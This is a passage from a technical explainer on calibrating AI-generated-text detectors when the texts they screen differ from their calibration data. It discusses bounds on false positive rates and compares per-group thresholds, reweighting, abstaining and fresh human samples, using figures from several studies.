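If new human documents are not exchangeable with the calibration documents, neither conformal p-values nor Neyman–Pearson classification guarantees the stated false positive rate.

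A weaker guarantee holds if the operator can limit the difference between the two populations. Suppose no kind of human document is more than r times as common in the screened batch as in the population behind the calibration set. Human documents that get flagged are then at most r times as common too, so a threshold with a false positive rate of α on the calibration population has a rate of at most rα on the new one. If the new documents are independent, the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can likewise rise to at most r times its target.

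In the earlier example, the group with the 10% false positive rate makes up 5% of authors. If that group made up 1% of the calibration population, r would be about 5. The detector's average rate would be 0.2% in calibration and 0.6% in use, which is within the limit. If the calibration population excluded the group entirely, r would be infinite and the guarantee would no longer hold.

A detector can wrongly flag far more human text when the texts it screens differ from those it was calibrated on. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency detector on Czech texts, mostly news and magazines. It wrongly flagged 1% of other human texts from the same collection, but 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) found that detectors with near-perfect accuracy on one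 kind of text often did much worse on another. None of the 80 linguistic features it examined explained the drop in every case, so an operator can't rule out a mismatch by checking that sentence length or vocabulary looks similar.

### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each group | Calibration documents for every group, and lower power in some | The target rate within each group, if its new members resemble those in the calibration set |
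| Reweighting the calibration set | A reliable estimate of how the populations differ | The target rate on average over the new population, if the weights are right |
| Abstaining | No verdict on many texts | The original guarantee for the remaining texts, if the decision to abstain ignores their scores |
| Fresh human samples | Supervised or recorded writing, collected repeatedly | The target rate for people writing under similar conditions |

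Setting a separate threshold for each group directly addresses differences in false accusation rates that an overall average hides, but the operator has to know each author's group. For first language or disability, the operator would have to collect sensitive information that authors may not want to give, or may misstate to get a more lenient threshold.

Such thresholds also make AI use harder to catch in the groups they protect. Suppose human scores are normally distributed, and the small group has a 10% false positive rate because its scores average 1.8 standard deviations above the majority's. If machine texts average five standard deviations above the majority, the usual threshold catches 97% of them. Reducing the small group's false positive rate to 0.1% requires a higher threshold, which catches only 54%. The operator could apply the higher threshold to everyone to avoid asking about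 group membership, but detection would then fall to 54% across the whole batch.

Calibrating separately for each combination of writer and text also multiplies the number of documents needed. Five language backgrounds, four lengths and six kinds of text make 120 combinations. In the earlier Neyman–Pearson example, a 1% false-positive rate required at least 299 documents, so the operator needs at least 35,880 for all 120. A 0.1% rate requires about 360,000.

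Reweighting makes better use of a small sample by giving more weight to calibration documents that resemble the target group. Xie and colleagues tried this for non-native students whose school allowed grammar correction. They had 385 essays by native speakers and up to 30 by non-native speakers, and aimed for a false positive rate of 5%. The last column gives the better result of their two weighting methods at each sample size.

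| Non-native essays available | Only those essays | All essays, unweighted | All essays, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (cannot flag anything) | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 0% (cannot flag anything) | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% |

Weighting removed much of the excess, but the rate remained above the target because the weights were only estimates. Calibrating on 30 of the group's own essays alone met the target and still caught 99.9% of the expanded essays. This suggests that collecting a few dozen essays from the group may be better than modelling the difference, at least for a 5% target. Reweighting also cannot represent writers absent from the calibration set, and choosing weights to match the whole batch corrects only its average rate.

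Abstaining makes sense for short texts. Janga and Zhan withhold all verdicts at a given length unless the detector appears able to catch a chosen share of machine text. When they required 80%, none of their three detectors qualified at any length up to 200 tokens. When they required 50%, only Binoculars qualified, and only at 200 tokens. The rule preserves the false positive guarantee because it depends on a text's length and not on its score. If an operator instead abstained after seeing a low score, the remaining human texts would be the high-scoring ones, and the error rate among the remaining verdicts would be higher.

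Collecting fresh human samples is the most direct way to deal with ageing calibration data, because the operator gets current writing without having to guess who used AI. A university could collect essays in supervised rooms or pay volunteers to record how they write. But someone writing for an hour without sources may produce different prose from someone who spends a week on an essay at home. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* criticises earlier research for looking for unequal treatment only in attributes of the writer, and argues that the conditions in which people write also affect detection. A calibration sample should therefore match the real task's writers, time limit, sources and permitted tools, but supervision becomes harder as the conditions become more realistic.
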